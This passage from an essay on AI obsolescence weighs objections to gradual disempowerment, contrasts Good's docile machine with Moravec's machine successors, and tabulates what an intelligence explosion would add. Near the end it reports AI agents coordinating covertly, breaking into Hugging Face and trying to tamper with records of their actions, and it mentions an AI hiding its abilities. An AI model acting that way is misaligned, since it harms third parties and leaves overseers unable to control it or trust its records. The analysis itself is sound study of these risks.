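The argument for gradual disempowerment needs AI to keep improving until it outperforms people in nearly every social role, but it doesn't need an intelligence explosion. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which criticises such gradual scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption they share. The argument therefore has the same weak points as the argument from continued progress, including the chance that people will decide to stop AI development. They are most likely to do so early on, when citizens still have most of the income, the votes and the jobs that matter. Kulveit and colleagues reply that companies profiting from AI will use their money to influence governments and public opinion before resistance can form. Companies do lobby in this way, though not always successfully.

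Another objection is that obedient AI would protect people. If everyone had a superhuman adviser on their side, they would see the danger coming and could organise against it. Better advice would help voters, but it would help workers less if strikes no longer cost employers anything, because understanding that they had lost their bargaining power would not restore it.

It is also unclear whether AI would gain control. If it did what the owners of companies wanted, power might pass to a few thousand people instead. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that even owners could keep control, because AI would make too many decisions too quickly for anyone to check. But an owner can replace a manager or sell a company without checking every decision. The outcome for everyone else might be much the same as if AI had taken control, but calling humans in general obsolete would be misleading if some were still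 giving the orders.

Finally, people don't always lose their influence when others stop needing their work. Pensioners have a lot of political power in many democracies. Norway earns a lot of money from oil and is still one of the most democratic countries. It had strong institutions before it found the oil, which suggests that a country can protect its citizens' influence if it prepares early enough. But Norway's officials, judges and soldiers are still human, so this example doesn't show what would happen if AI replaced them too.

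These objections make gradual disempowerment less likely than Kulveit and colleagues suggest, but still plausible. Their case so far relies mostly on historical comparisons. They propose measurements that would test it better, including the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes and AI's share of national income, counted separately from the shares of labour and capital. If both rose steadily while governments became less responsive to voters, the hypothesis would look much stronger.

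### Good's servant and Moravec's children

Good's condition that the first ultraintelligent machine be docile is about political obsolescence. A docile machine would still make people economically obsolete, at least as inventors, because they would no longer need to invent anything. But people would decide what the machine was for, much as the owner of a large estate can give orders without knowing how to do the work.

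Moravec imagined a future without such control and welcomed it. *Mind Children* (1988) describes intelligent machines as humanity's offspring. People would benefit from the machines' work for a while, but the machines would eventually go their own way, as children do, and humans would fade away. Moravec thought little need be lost, because the machines would carry on human culture and take it much further than biological humans could.

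Moravec and Good could agree on every forecast and still disagree about which future to aim for. Machine successors might be an improvement if what matters is the continued growth of knowledge and intelligence, but Moravec's future is a catastrophe if it matters that people alive now and their descendants can live as they choose.

The comparison with children also assumes a lot. Children usually inherit many of their parents' feelings and learn some of their values, whereas a machine might share neither. It might not even be conscious, in which case it couldn't enjoy the culture it carried on. Parents also don't normally expect their children to displace them while they are still alive, as machines might do to humans.

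### What an explosion would add

Most forms of obsolescence could arrive through gradual progress alone:

| Form of obsolescence | Does it need an explosion? | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| People lose particular jobs | No | AI that does those jobs acceptably for less money |
| Growth no longer depends on human work | No | AI that can do all essential work, and far more computing power |
| Wages fall below subsistence | No | AI that bids up the price of scarce land or energy |
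| People slowly lose political influence | No | Institutions that hand over decisions and stop depending on citizens |
| An AI or a small group takes control before anyone can respond | Usually | A large lead over everyone else |

The last row includes the word "usually" because such a lead could also come from a discontinuity or from an AI hiding its abilities while it improved at an ordinary pace.

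For the other forms, an explosion would mainly reduce the time people have to react. Chan and colleagues point out that defences often depend on slow work in the physical world. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, for example, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to one patient at a time. Laws and elections are also slow, so a country that might have adapted to losing most office jobs over thirty years could fail to adapt if it lost them in three.

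An explosion would also make it easier to bypass institutions. Chan and colleagues note that checks on power work only while nobody can vastly outthink everyone else. A company or government that led an explosion might be able to do that, and so might an AI that its developers no longer controlled. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which about 1,200 of OpenAI's internal agents, which were supposed to complete cybersecurity tests separately, coordinated through a makeshift message board. The agents got onto the internet, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. No institution had decided to allow any of this, though the agents were nowhere near taking over a country.

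With gradual progress, people would probably lose economic importance first and political influence later, as Kulveit and colleagues describe. A software explosion might reverse this order, provided it wasn't confined to narrow capabilities such as programming. AI could become better than any government at planning and persuasion within a year or two, while the factories to make robots still had to be built. Plumbers and nurses might then have as much work as before, even though human decisions no longer had much influence.
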